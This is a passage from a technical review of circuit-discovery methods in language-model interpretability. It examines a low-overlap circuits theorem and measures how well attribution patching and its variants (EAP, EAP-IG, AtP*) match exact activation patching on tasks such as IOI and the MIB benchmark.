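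Their central assumption is that the effect of edges on the logits "can be locally approximated by a linear map". If $z(x)$ is the full model's vector of logits for the prompt *x* and $z^C(x)$ is the vector that the circuit *C* produces, they write

$$z^C(x) = z(x) + \sum_{e \in C} J_e(x) + r_C(x), \qquad \|r_C(x)\|_\infty \le \eta$$

Here $J_e(x)$ is the first-order contribution of keeping edge *e*, and $r_C(x)$ is the remainder. The constant *η* bounds the error in every logit, for every prompt in the task and every circuit the theorem covers.

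The proof then becomes a counting problem:

1. For each edge, list its contributions $J_e(x)$ to all the logits of interest on all *N* prompts. Chen and colleagues call this list the edge's signature. If each prompt supplies *m* numbers, the signature has *D* = *Nm* entries.
2. Add the signatures of the edges in a circuit to get the circuit's predicted effect. If no entry of any signature exceeds *B* in size, a circuit with *s* edges has a total between −*sB* and *sB* in every entry.
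3. Divide this range into steps of size *δ*, which splits the space of possible totals into at most *K* cells:

$$K \le \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

4. Compare *K* with the number of possible circuits. If the model has *E* edges, it has $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of size *s*. If that exceeds *K*, two circuits must share a cell, so their totals differ by at most *δ* in every entry.
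5. To get two circuits with little overlap, require some cell to hold more circuits than could all overlap heavily with any one of them. Chen and colleagues measure overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit.

The last part of the proof uses the same margin argument as Asiaee's guarantee to show that logits that are close enough give identical answers. The answer stays the same if every logit changes by less than half the margin. Chen and colleagues require this on every prompt, so the prompt with the smallest margin limits how much the logits can change.

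### Whether the premises hold

The counting step shows that two circuits produce similar logits, but not that either produces the full model's logits. Two circuits that both output nothing useful would also share a cell. Chen and colleagues state that each circuit in the matching pair lies within *δ* + *η* of the full model, but this does not follow from the match. Elsewhere they assume that the logits of any pruned circuit stay within *δ* of the full model's. This assumption and the margin condition together make every circuit, even one with no edges, faithful before the counting step.

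A narrower argument would avoid this gap. If one could show that enough circuits of a given size produce nearly the same logits as the full model, the counting step would imply that two of them overlap little. But showing this requires evidence about how many faithful circuits exist, which is close to the question the theorem was meant to answer.

The linear formula also has a mistake in its starting point. It begins with the full model's logits and adds the contributions of the edges that the circuit keeps. A circuit that keeps every edge should leave the logits unchanged, so all the contributions would have to add up to nearly zero. An expansion around the full model should instead subtract the contributions of the removed edges. This correction leaves the difference between two circuits unchanged, so the counting still works. Under the corrected linear formula, a sparse circuit's logits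 match the full model's only if the contributions of all the edges it removes nearly cancel.

Linearity itself fails for edges in series. Chen and colleagues say that if the activation patterns stay fixed, the computation in a piecewise-linear network is exactly linear in what the edges add to the stream. That does not make it linear in the masks. Take two linear components in successive layers, which multiply their inputs by $w_0$ and $w_1$ and have masks $m_0$ and $m_1$. The final stream is

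$$x + m_0 w_0 x + m_1 w_1 x + m_0 m_1 w_0 w_1 x$$

The last term is present only if the circuit keeps both components, so it isn't part of either component's signature. A deep network has such a term for every path through several components. Fixing the activation patterns removes the curvature inside each component but not these products.

Leaving out normalisation matters most when a circuit removes a large part of the stream. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the stream is (3, 4) and the metric is the first coordinate divided by the stream's length. If one edge supplies the 3 and another supplies the 4, the full gradient gives linear estimates of −0.384 for removing the first edge and +0.384 for removing the second, which add up to zero. The exact single effects are −0.6 and +0.4, and removing both edges leaves no signal. The estimates cancel because shrinking both contributions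 by the same proportion leaves the normalised stream unchanged. Zeroing every edge into the logits shrinks all the contributions together in this way, down to zero.

These circuits are also far from the full network around which the formula expands. Chen and colleagues' circuits typically keep about 3% of the edges and set the rest to zero. Miller and colleagues warn that zero ablation can take a model well outside its normal range of activations. Even in the tanh example, where only two edges are missing, a valid *η* has to be at least 0.965, almost the full clean value of the metric. In GPT-2 small, the interaction between the IOI circuit and the remaining heads was 2.52, while the full model's mean logit difference on the task was 3.56. These figures come from different sets of prompts, and the 2.52 measures interaction rather than the full remainder, but they give no reason to think *η*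 is small compared with the smallest margin.

Even if all these premises held, the counting step would cover very few prompts. GPT-2 small's full graph has 32,491 edges, which gives far more circuits to count than the 156 outputs in the proof. For circuits of 1,000 edges, with the tolerance *δ* equal to the largest contribution of any edge, the argument can guarantee that at least two circuits agree on up to 586 numbers. If the two circuits may share no more than 5% of their edges, the guarantee covers only 6 numbers, or six prompts with one number each. When the output is the whole vocabulary, a single prompt produces 50,257 numbers. Many of the cells are probably empty, so more circuits may agree than the guarantee implies, but counting alone does not establish this.

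### Low-overlap circuits found by search

Chen and colleagues' experimental evidence does not depend on the theorem or on linear estimates. They used the search method DiscoGP, which learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent. It favors small circuits that give the right answer and whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. They added a penalty for reusing edges from circuits found earlier. They then ran each circuit with all other edges set to zero, so the measured accuracy reflects every interaction.

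On IOI, Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. On the other tasks, which test grammatical agreement and the completion of Python documentation, the overlap between two circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%. Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance, though two random sets of edges the same sizes as the IOI circuits would share about 46, roughly half as many as the circuits did. The IOI circuits also differed more in their edges than in their nodes, since 64.2% of the nodes in either circuit were in both.

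Repeating the search 20 times gave circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6% and a combined total of 7,382 edges. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against a common core. But those 11 edges alone gave an accuracy of over 90%. Three of them gave 86.7%, and removing these three from the circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. Two circuits can therefore share very few edges and still depend on the same small route. The results are good evidence that more than one set of edges can do the task, but weaker evidence that the model has 20 independent ways of doing it.

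The choice of objective also affects the overlap. Edge Pruning, another method that learns masks, found IOI circuits with a minimum overlap of 34% when the aim was to match the full model's output distribution. The minimum fell to 6.4% when the aim was only to predict the correct name, which many more circuits can do.

ACDC found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. With resample ablation, the circuits from different orders shared 174 edges out of a combined 608. If effects added up, each edge would have the same effect whatever ACDC had already removed, and the order would not matter. But some of this dependence on order comes from the metric, because KL divergence from the full model is not additive even for small changes.

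### Three edges on one path

The three edges that gave 86.7% accuracy form a single path. The first carries the input to the MLP in layer 0, the second carries that MLP's output to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and the third carries the head's output to the logits. In the full model, this head is one of those that lower the correct name's logit. The same behaviour probably explains why the path works on its own. With nothing reaching its query and key inputs, the head should attend roughly evenly to the whole prompt. It would then lower the repeated name's logit twice and the correct name's only once, leaving the correct name with the higher logit.

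Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the otherwise complete model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The accuracy losses from removing each edge alone add up to 0.4 percentage points, but removing all three together lowers accuracy by 68.8 points. Accuracy is not additive, but it measures only whether the correct name's logit is above the other name's, so it can drop suddenly even when the effects on the logit difference are additive. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on every prompt and each removal lowers it by 2. Removing one edge leaves a difference of 1, so every answer is still right. Removing a second takes it to −1, and every answer is wrong. A strong interaction between the edges could produce the same drop, so the table alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

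Accuracy stops falling after the second removal, which hints that the edges interact. If their effects were additive and similar on all prompts, removing the third edge should make more answers wrong. But the effects could still be additive if the edges matter little on the 31% of prompts that the model still answers correctly.

The result is harder to explain because the edges form a path. Removing any one of them breaks the path, so removing another should have no further effect through it, and the extra damage must come through other routes. There are few such routes for the second and third edges. Both connect to head 7, and once its direct connection to the logits is removed, its output can reach them only through the MLP in layer 10 and the components of layer 11. A fall in accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6% through so few components would be surprising, particularly since Vaidyanathan and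 colleagues found that ablating this head raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the full model. An accuracy well below 50% also means that the damaged model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one on most prompts.

Chen and colleagues conclude that no single edge in the path is indispensable, and removing the edges one at a time supports this for the full model. When they banned all three edges, their search could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the complete IOI task. It succeeded only when they split the prompts by the order of the names, so that the correct answer was always the first name mentioned in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit can solve either half by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice, so these circuits do not show that the model has another way of doing the original task.

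Recording the logit difference instead of accuracy would settle whether the three edges interact. Each edge can be kept or removed, which makes eight combinations, so eight runs per prompt would give every single-edge, pairwise and three-way term exactly.

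## How closely linear estimates match exact interventions

Linear estimates can be wrong about the size of effects and still rank components in nearly the right order. In Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, Zhang and Wang found that the estimates for the five most important attention heads were off by about half the range of the exact effects. But the ranking of all the heads was closer to the exact ranking than in any other setting where they compared rankings. A circuit chosen from the highest scores can also work well or badly for reasons that neither comparison measures, so size, ranking and circuit quality need separate tests.

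### Single edges on the Docstring task

Syed and colleagues compared edge scores from attribution patching with the results of activation patching. They used the Docstring task because its four-layer model is small. A straight line fitted to the two sets of scores explained 27% of the variance (R² = 0.27) and had a slope of 0.531. They called the correlation fairly weak and took the slope to mean that attribution patching makes edges look twice as important as they are.

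The slope alone does not support that reading. A least-squares line for predicting *y* from *x* has the slope

$$b = r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}$$

where *r* is the correlation and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio of the standard deviations is 0.531/0.52, or 1.02. The estimates and the exact effects are spread out by almost the same amount. If every estimate were twice the exact effect, the estimates would have twice the spread. Here the slope is low because the points are scattered.

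Fitting the line in the other direction gives a slope of 0.27/0.531, or 0.51. Each line only describes an average, and edges with unusually large scores on one measure tend to have less extreme scores on the other. EAP selects edges by their estimates, so halving a high score gives a better guess at that edge's exact effect. This doesn't show that EAP inflates edges in general, because the same reasoning applied to both slopes would make the estimates both twice as large and half as large as the exact effects.

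The scatter is the more serious problem. If the linear estimates and the exact effects have the same average, these figures imply a root-mean-square error of 97% to 99% of the standard deviation of the exact effects. Assigning every edge the average exact effect would give an error of 100%, so the raw estimates are barely better at measuring the size of effects. Halving every estimate would reduce the error to about 85%.

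Syed and colleagues have better evidence of overestimation for a few outlying edges. They moved the value on each of these edges gradually from clean to corrupted and recorded the metric along the way. For the edge with the most extreme estimate, corruption slightly raised the logit difference, and the estimate exaggerated the increase because the curve started steep and then flattened. The curves for the other outliers had the same shape. But if these edges are overestimated while the overall spreads are equal, the estimates for the remaining edges are probably too small on the whole.

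This comparison covers one task in a model without MLPs, so it is weak evidence about edges in GPT-2 small, where MLPs send and receive many of the signals. Cheng and colleagues' test of image and text routes through attention heads comes closest to a comparison of paths. Their estimates had the right sign for more than 90% of routes, but a route in that test is part of one head's output and includes everything the output later affects.

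### Effect sizes for components

There is more evidence about components. The table gives Zhang and Wang's results for attention heads without any correction. The error is the average gap between the estimated and exact effects of the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The overlap is the share of those five heads that are also in the top five by estimate. Kendall's τ compares the rankings of all heads by estimated and exact effect, and is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

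| Model | Task | Prompts for the error | Error, top five | Overlap, top five | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 100 | 18.1% | 87.6% | 0.57 |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 280 | 22.3% | 81.6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IOI | 50 | 14.8% | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | IOI | 50 | 16.5% | 86.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 50 | 19.8% | 77.6% | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | 200 | 44.1% | 69.5% | 0.69 |
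| Pythia-410M | Greater-Than | 200 | 35.7% | 74.3% | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Greater-Than | 50 | 7.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Greater-Than | 200 | 19.5% | – | – |
| Pythia-410M | Factual recall | 55 | 68.7% | 31.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Factual recall | 35 | 41.6% | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual recall | 55 | 51.7% | 47.3% | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual recall | 55 | 53.2% | 46.2% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | Factual recall | 55 | 60.8% | – | – |

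The lowest error, 7.4%, is doubtful. Zhang and Wang note that the Greater-Than task requires a two-digit number to be a single token, and Gemma splits such numbers into several tokens. Without that result, the errors range from 14.8% to 68.7%.

With an error of 68.7%, the estimates give almost no information about the size of the effects. Suppose the five largest effects are 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and all the other heads have effects near zero. The range is then about 1, and a method that estimated zero for every head would have an error of 72%. The estimates are much more informative on IOI, where the errors are 15% to 22%.

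How closely the linear estimates match exact interventions varies more with the task than with the size of the model. The match on IOI is about as close for Llama-3.1-8B as for GPT-2 small, which has roughly a sixtieth of the parameters, but it is far worse on factual recall than on IOI for every model with both figures. Zhang and Wang also corrupted the prompts differently, swapping names for IOI and replacing one token with a random one for the other two tasks, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference between tasks comes from the corruption.

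Changing only the type of ablation can change the error a great deal, so an accuracy figure for one type may not hold for another. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error for a head was 7.4% with a random token, 16.1% with activations from another prompt and 18.3% with zero ablation. On IOI, zero ablation gave a larger median error than activations from another prompt in GPT-2 small (13.2% against 4.9%) but a smaller one in Pythia-410M (9.4% against 13.3%).

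These medians are much lower than the errors in the table because most heads are easy to estimate. In Zhang and Wang's general tests, the median error for heads was between 4% and 8% in all four models they measured. Larger units were harder to estimate, with median errors of 42.1% for the whole residual stream in GPT-2 small and 45.6% for MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The median can be low even when many estimates are bad. The detection rates that Zhang and Wang report for their reliability score imply that about 16% of the estimates had errors above 50% in a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M.

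Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, found an even worse match for MLPs. They tested eight models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names were swapped, using logit difference as the metric. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.006. Attribution patching fell short of their own method more clearly on MLP outputs and the residual stream than on attention outputs.

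The correlation between estimated and exact effects can be near zero even when most estimates are accurate. Suppose 99 components have exact effects with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their estimates are perfect. Adding one component that has no effect but an estimate of 30 lowers the correlation over all 100 to 0.32. The correlation can also be 1 when every estimate is ten times too large.

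Linear estimates of the effects of individual features can correlate almost perfectly with the exact effects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that describes the residual stream as a sum of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small on 50 IOI prompts and found correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996 between estimated and exact effects. One feature usually carries only a small part of the stream, so replacing it is a much smaller change than replacing the stream. However, the mean absolute error was 14 times as large in layer 9 as in layer 5, and a few features with large effects could account for most of the correlation.

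Results also differ between models outside language modelling. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two methods on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. For GR00T N1.7, the estimated effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 with the exact ones. For π0.5, attribution patching estimated that changing the direction words in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative. For the other types of change, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones.

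Using more prompts does not necessarily fix such errors, because averaging reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that when attribution patching gave a wrong estimate for a component on one set of prompts, its estimate for that component tended to have a similar error, with the same sign, on another set. They also found that errors were concentrated in a few components, with four accounting for 80% of the total error in an example on GPT-2.

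### Rankings

Zhang and Wang call the overall rankings strong, with values of τ from 0.35 to 0.72. If there are no ties, τ = 0.35 means the estimates put 67.5% of all pairs of heads in the right order, and τ = 0.72 means 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these pairs consist of heads that barely matter, though, so their order makes little difference.

The top-five overlap measures agreement on the heads that researchers care about, and it can differ greatly from τ. Gemma-2-2B has the highest τ on factual recall, but its top-five overlap on that task is only 47.3%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, τ is only 0.35 but the overlap is 81.6%. Part of the difference comes from averaging. The overlap of five heads on a single prompt must be a multiple of 20%, so a figure such as 47.3% must be an average over separate prompts. For τ, Zhang and Wang averaged each head's absolute scores over the prompts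 before ranking the heads. The ranking for a whole task can therefore be much more accurate than the ranking for any one prompt.

This helps explain how well attribution patching did on IOI in GPT-2 small. With results averaged over 50 prompts, 19 of the top 20 heads by estimate were also in the top 20 by exact effect. The estimates missed head 11 in layer 4, the false negative discussed earlier. On Greater-Than in the same model, the average overlap fell from about 70% for the top five heads to 49% for the top 20. Agreement can fall as the list gets longer, because the list then includes heads whose effects are small and similar.

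Kramár and colleagues evaluated rankings by patching components in order of their estimates and counting the runs needed to find the *n* most important ones. With a perfect ranking, this takes *n* runs, but one bad false negative can make the search much longer. In the GPT-2 example, finding the top seven heads takes at least 27 runs, because head 11 in layer 4 is 7th by exact effect but 27th by estimate.

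By this measure, plain attribution patching did significantly better than every other approximation tested, except the paper's improved version of it. The other approximations still did better than patching components without any estimate to guide the order. The tests included Pythia-12B, which has many saturation errors. Even an imperfect ranking can save most of the work of searching through every component.

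Tokens can be ranked in the same way. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each token in a written chain of reasoning contributes to a model's answer. The paper tests Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It uses two scores. The first estimates the loss from removing a token's contribution to the residual stream, and the second estimates the gain from supplying only that contribution.

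| Intervention | Agreement on the top 30% of tokens | Agreement on the top 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a token's contribution | 72% | 81% |
| Supplying only that contribution | 68% | 76% |
| Random choice | 30% | 50% |

The higher figures for the top 50% are mostly due to chance. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect agreement with the exact selection, the estimates score slightly above the midpoint. They score 0.60 for the top 30% and 0.62 for the top 50% under removal, and 0.54 and 0.52 under the other intervention.

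Zhao and colleagues also removed tokens' contributions gradually, one layer at a time, in eight chains of reasoning. Among the positions and layers with the largest effects, the median effect stayed within about 10% of the linear prediction. This is compatible with the imperfect rankings because individual tokens can be well above or below the prediction even when the median is close to it.

### EAP compared with ACDC

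Syed and colleagues tested whether EAP finds the edges in circuits that researchers had identified by hand for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. For each number of edges kept, they calculated the share of the reference circuit's edges that EAP found and the share of other edges that it wrongly included. They plotted the first share against the second, so a larger area under the curve means better recovery. EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third.

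"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" concludes that EAP outperforms ACDC overall, given that it needs much less compute. ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the number of forward passes it needs grows no faster than the number of edges, which is roughly proportional to the square of the number of nodes. The paper incorrectly describes this growth as exponential in the number of nodes, but EAP still saves a lot of compute in a model the size of GPT-2 small.

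The individual scores on IOI also look sensible, since edges in the reference circuit tended to score further from zero than other edges. Only six edges outside the circuit had an absolute score above 0.25, and some of those may belong in it, because the circuits found by hand are incomplete.

The area under the curve can make a circuit seem to have fewer wrong edges than it does, because most edges belong to no circuit. Suppose the reference circuit in GPT-2 small had 211 edges, like the one Khadka found with ACDC. A method that wrongly included just 1% of the other edges would add 323, more than the whole reference circuit, yet its result would still look excellent at that point on the curve.

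EAP estimates each edge's effect in the intact network, while ACDC tests edges in a network that has already lost others. Syed and colleagues were surprised that EAP, which approximates activation patching, could do better than ACDC, which uses it. But because the two methods measure different effects, this result is no evidence that linear estimates rank edges better than exact effects do. Testing that would require comparing EAP with a ranking of all edges by their exact effects in the intact network. Syed and colleagues included this ranking only on Docstring, because it took too much computation on GPT-2 small.

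### Faithfulness on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A new task has no earlier circuit, found by hand, to compare with. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) mainly test whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. They use four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They also trained a fifth model to contain a known IOI circuit, so that they could check a circuit's edges directly.

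Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual version that supplies the activations for edges outside the circuit. The metric is a logit difference between the correct answers to the two versions. If *m*(*C*) is its value for the circuit, *m*(*N*) for the full network and *m*(∅) for the network with everything ablated, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

To avoid depending on one choice of circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combine the results into two scores:

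$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion *k* of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits do the task better, and like faithfulness, it can exceed 1. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's in either direction, so 0 is best.

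Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over the edges performed best. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the two strongest attribution methods were EAP with counterfactual activations and a version of EAP with integrated gradients. Plain linear estimates can therefore compete with more elaborate ways of finding circuits.

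Zhang and Wang later ran plain EAP through the official evaluation on its public test set. Edges are selected by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

| Model | Task | CPR of EAP | CMD of EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 1.19 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI | 0.27 | 0.041 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice | 0.86 | 0.086 |
| Gemma-2 2B | IOI | 1.28 | 0.045 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Multiple choice | 1.47 | 0.071 |
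| Gemma-2 2B | ARC, easy questions | 1.43 | 0.037 |

CMD gives very little weight to small circuits, so the near-perfect values don't show that small circuits are faithful. Because *k* runs evenly from 0 to 1, half of the score comes from circuits with more than half of the model's edges, and only 5% comes from circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges. Suppose a method's circuits in GPT-2 small recovered nothing with up to 650 edges (2% of the total) and were perfect with 1,625 or more (5%). Its CMD under the benchmark's rule would be 0.034, slightly better than EAP's actual score on IOI. Researchers often look for circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges. Khadka's IOI circuit had 0.6%, and Chen and colleagues' circuits typically had about 3%. Judging a circuit that small requires its faithfulness at that size, not the integrated score.

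EAP's CPR of 0.27 for Qwen-2.5 on IOI reflects a failure that isn't visible in its CMD. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included every edge would have a CPR of 0.25. Unless some of the smaller circuits had negative faithfulness, the one with half of the model's edges must have recovered less than 5% of the behaviour. When edges were selected by absolute score instead, the CMD was 0.041, so the circuit of the same size was within about 10% of full faithfulness. EAP had evidently found edges that mattered, but selecting those with the most favourable signed scores left out essential ones.

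Wrong signs are a likely cause, because a signed ranking puts an edge that supports the answer at the bottom if its estimate is negative. A ranking by absolute value can still put that edge near the top. Averaging gradients between the clean and corrupted runs raised the CPR to 1.64 with the same selection rule, so signed selection was not the only problem.

Later work has used MIB mainly to test changes to EAP. Edin and colleagues replaced EAP's gradients with ones adjusted for interactions in attention, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that the rules from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also work well for edges between large components. A 2025 competition produced further entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were particularly effective.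 The success of filtering suggests that some high scores depend too much on the sample of prompts.

In preliminary tests for *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes when closing parentheses, EAP and similar approximations did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. The study used exact patching instead, with a target of 90% faithfulness. But it searched only for important attention heads and kept every MLP in the circuit, which makes high faithfulness easier to reach, so the two approaches were not tested under the same conditions.

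### How rough estimates can select good circuits

Selecting a circuit only requires deciding which edges to keep, so large errors in the estimates do no harm if they don't close the gap between the important edges and the rest. Suppose 50 edges have effects between 0.1 and 1, and 950 have effects below 0.01. If every estimate is wrong by a factor of up to three in either direction, the important edges all score at least 0.033 and the others score at most 0.03. The 50 highest-scoring edges are still the correct ones, even though an edge with an effect of 0.3 may score anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

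When there is no such gap, small errors can change which edges the circuit includes. This may be why head rankings in GPT-2 small agreed very well on IOI but less well on Greater-Than, where the overlap fell as the list grew longer. Each edge swapped at the cutoff may matter little, but swapping many of them can still affect faithfulness.

Some errors also preserve the order of the edges. Doubling every estimate doesn't change the ranking. Adding the same amount to every estimate preserves a signed ranking, which is relevant because Zhang and colleagues found that errors on a single prompt often share a sign. But adding the same amount can change a ranking by absolute value. If two edges have effects of 0.3 and −0.4, adding 0.2 to both gives 0.5 and −0.2, so the weaker edge ranks first.

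Keeping more edges also reduces the harm from estimation errors. An overestimated edge may take the place of a more important one, but including it usually does little harm in itself, since the full model contains it anyway. Leaving out an important edge because its effect was underestimated is worse, but this is less likely in a larger circuit. These errors therefore have less effect on the integrated scores in MIB, which give most of their weight to large circuits.

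Better estimates of single effects don't always lead to better circuits. When Zhang and Wang added the quadratic term for IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the error on the top five heads fell from 16.5% to 9.1%. Adding it to the edge scores for the same model and task worsened the CMD from 0.045 to 0.051. The CMD also worsened on the multiple-choice task, from 0.071 to 0.092, but improved in the other four settings. The quadratic term improves only the prediction for removing a single edge, while a circuit test also depends on the interactions among the thousands of edges it removes.

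## Reducing the error

Measuring one edge's effect exactly takes one forward pass, so a correction that needs several passes per edge is slower than exact measurement. To save time, a correction has to use the same passes for many edges, which often changes what it estimates.

### Averaging gradients along one edge's curve

The linear estimate uses the slope at the clean end of an edge's curve. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to attribute a network's output to its inputs, uses the average slope instead. For one edge, the method moves the edge's value from clean to ablated in *S* steps, leaves every other edge alone and averages the gradients:

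$$\Delta_{u \to v} \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \delta_u^\top \nabla F_v\!\left(r_v + \frac{k - \tfrac{1}{2}}{S}\, \delta_u\right)$$

This version takes each gradient at the midpoint of its step. As *S* grows, the average approaches the integral of the slope, which is the exact effect.

In the two-edge tanh example, removing one edge moves the component's input from 3 to 1.5. Its output falls by 0.0899, but the linear estimate is only 0.0148. Dividing the change in input into two equal steps gives midpoints of 2.625 and 1.875, where the slopes are 0.0208 and 0.0898. Multiplying the average slope by 1.5 gives an estimate of 0.083. Using four midpoints gives 0.088.

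Isolated integrated gradients need a separate path for every edge, which makes them slow. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for one task. Patching the same heads exactly takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Isolated integrated gradients are therefore a poor substitute for patching, though they are useful for studying where an error comes from.

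### Moving every edge at once

EAP-IG, the variant that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in "Have Faith in Faithfulness", needs only one path for the whole network. It moves the input embeddings in a straight line from the clean prompt *e* to the corrupted prompt *e′*, reruns the model at *S* points and averages the gradients at each component's input:

$$\text{score}_{u \to v} = \delta_u^\top \; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla_{r_v} m\!\left(e + \frac{k}{S}(e' - e)\right)$$

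This takes *S* forward and *S* backward passes per prompt pair, regardless of the number of edges. But the scores do not approach the exact single-edge effects as *S* grows, because every other edge also changes along the path. In the tanh example, if both edges shrink in proportion as the input moves, the component's input goes from 3 to 0. Each edge's score then approaches 0.498, more than five times the exact effect of removing that edge alone. The two scores add up to 0.995, the exact effect of removing both.

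A second difference remains even in a network with a single route. Suppose that a component *u* squares the input *x*, that the metric squares *u*'s output, and that *x* is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching *u* lowers the metric from 1 to 0. The gradient at *u*'s output is 2*x*², which averages ⅔ along the path, so EAP-IG predicts a fall of ⅔. The error arises because EAP-IG averages over evenly spaced values of *x*, but *u*'s output does not change evenly with *x*. Isolated integrated gradients move *u*'s output itself in a straight line, which gives the correct fall of 1.

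The joint path may be an advantage for circuit selection. A circuit test ablates most of the network at once, so an edge that matters only when its backup is missing should get a high score. EAP-IG had a higher CPR than plain EAP in all six of Zhang and Wang's tests on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. As measured by CMD, its circuits were closer than plain EAP's to the full model's behaviour in the three GPT-2 and Qwen tests, but further from it in the three Gemma tests. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, its CPR was 3.29, meaning that on average its circuits favoured the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does.

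A straight path also places many of its points where the network is saturated. In the tanh example, half of an evenly spaced joint path lies above an input of 1.5, but that half accounts for only 9% of the total change. To avoid saturated regions, Lin Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) designed *EAP-GP*, which chooses each step of its path from the difference between the gradients on the clean and corrupted inputs. All edges still move together, so the scores don't measure the effects of single edges. The choice of path can also affect how the total is divided among the edges, since the average gradient depends on the path.

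### Recomputing attention and dropping layers

Kramár and colleagues keep the clean-run gradient but address two failures. Their method, AtP\*, calculates the attention softmax exactly instead of approximating it linearly, and reduces cancellation by removing one layer's gradients at a time.

To correct the estimate for a query, they combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and compute the resulting attention weights. If *s* is the list of clean weights and *s′* the new list, the estimate is

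$$\hat\Delta_{\text{query}} = (s' - s)^\top\, \nabla_s m(x)$$

In the earlier example of a saturated head, an ablation lowered the logit difference by 1.46, but the linear estimate was 0.03. The corrected estimate is also 1.46, because everything after the softmax in that example was linear.

Keys are harder because each key affects the attention from every later position. Recomputing all the weights for each patched key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that patching one key changes only one score per query. If that score changes by $\Delta a$, the new weight on the token is

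$$s'_t = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{s_t}{1 - s_t} + \Delta a\right)$$

and all the other weights shrink or grow by the same factor. The time is then proportional to the square of the prompt length, as in ordinary attention. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

Edges require more recomputation because each edge into a head changes the query by a different amount and so produces different attention weights. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 10,440 edges into query inputs, and as many into key inputs. The correction still requires no extra backward pass, because it can use the stored gradients at the attention weights for all these edges.

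The second fix, GradDrop, is for components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's *L* layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. If $\hat\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the estimate without layer ℓ, the final score for one prompt pair is

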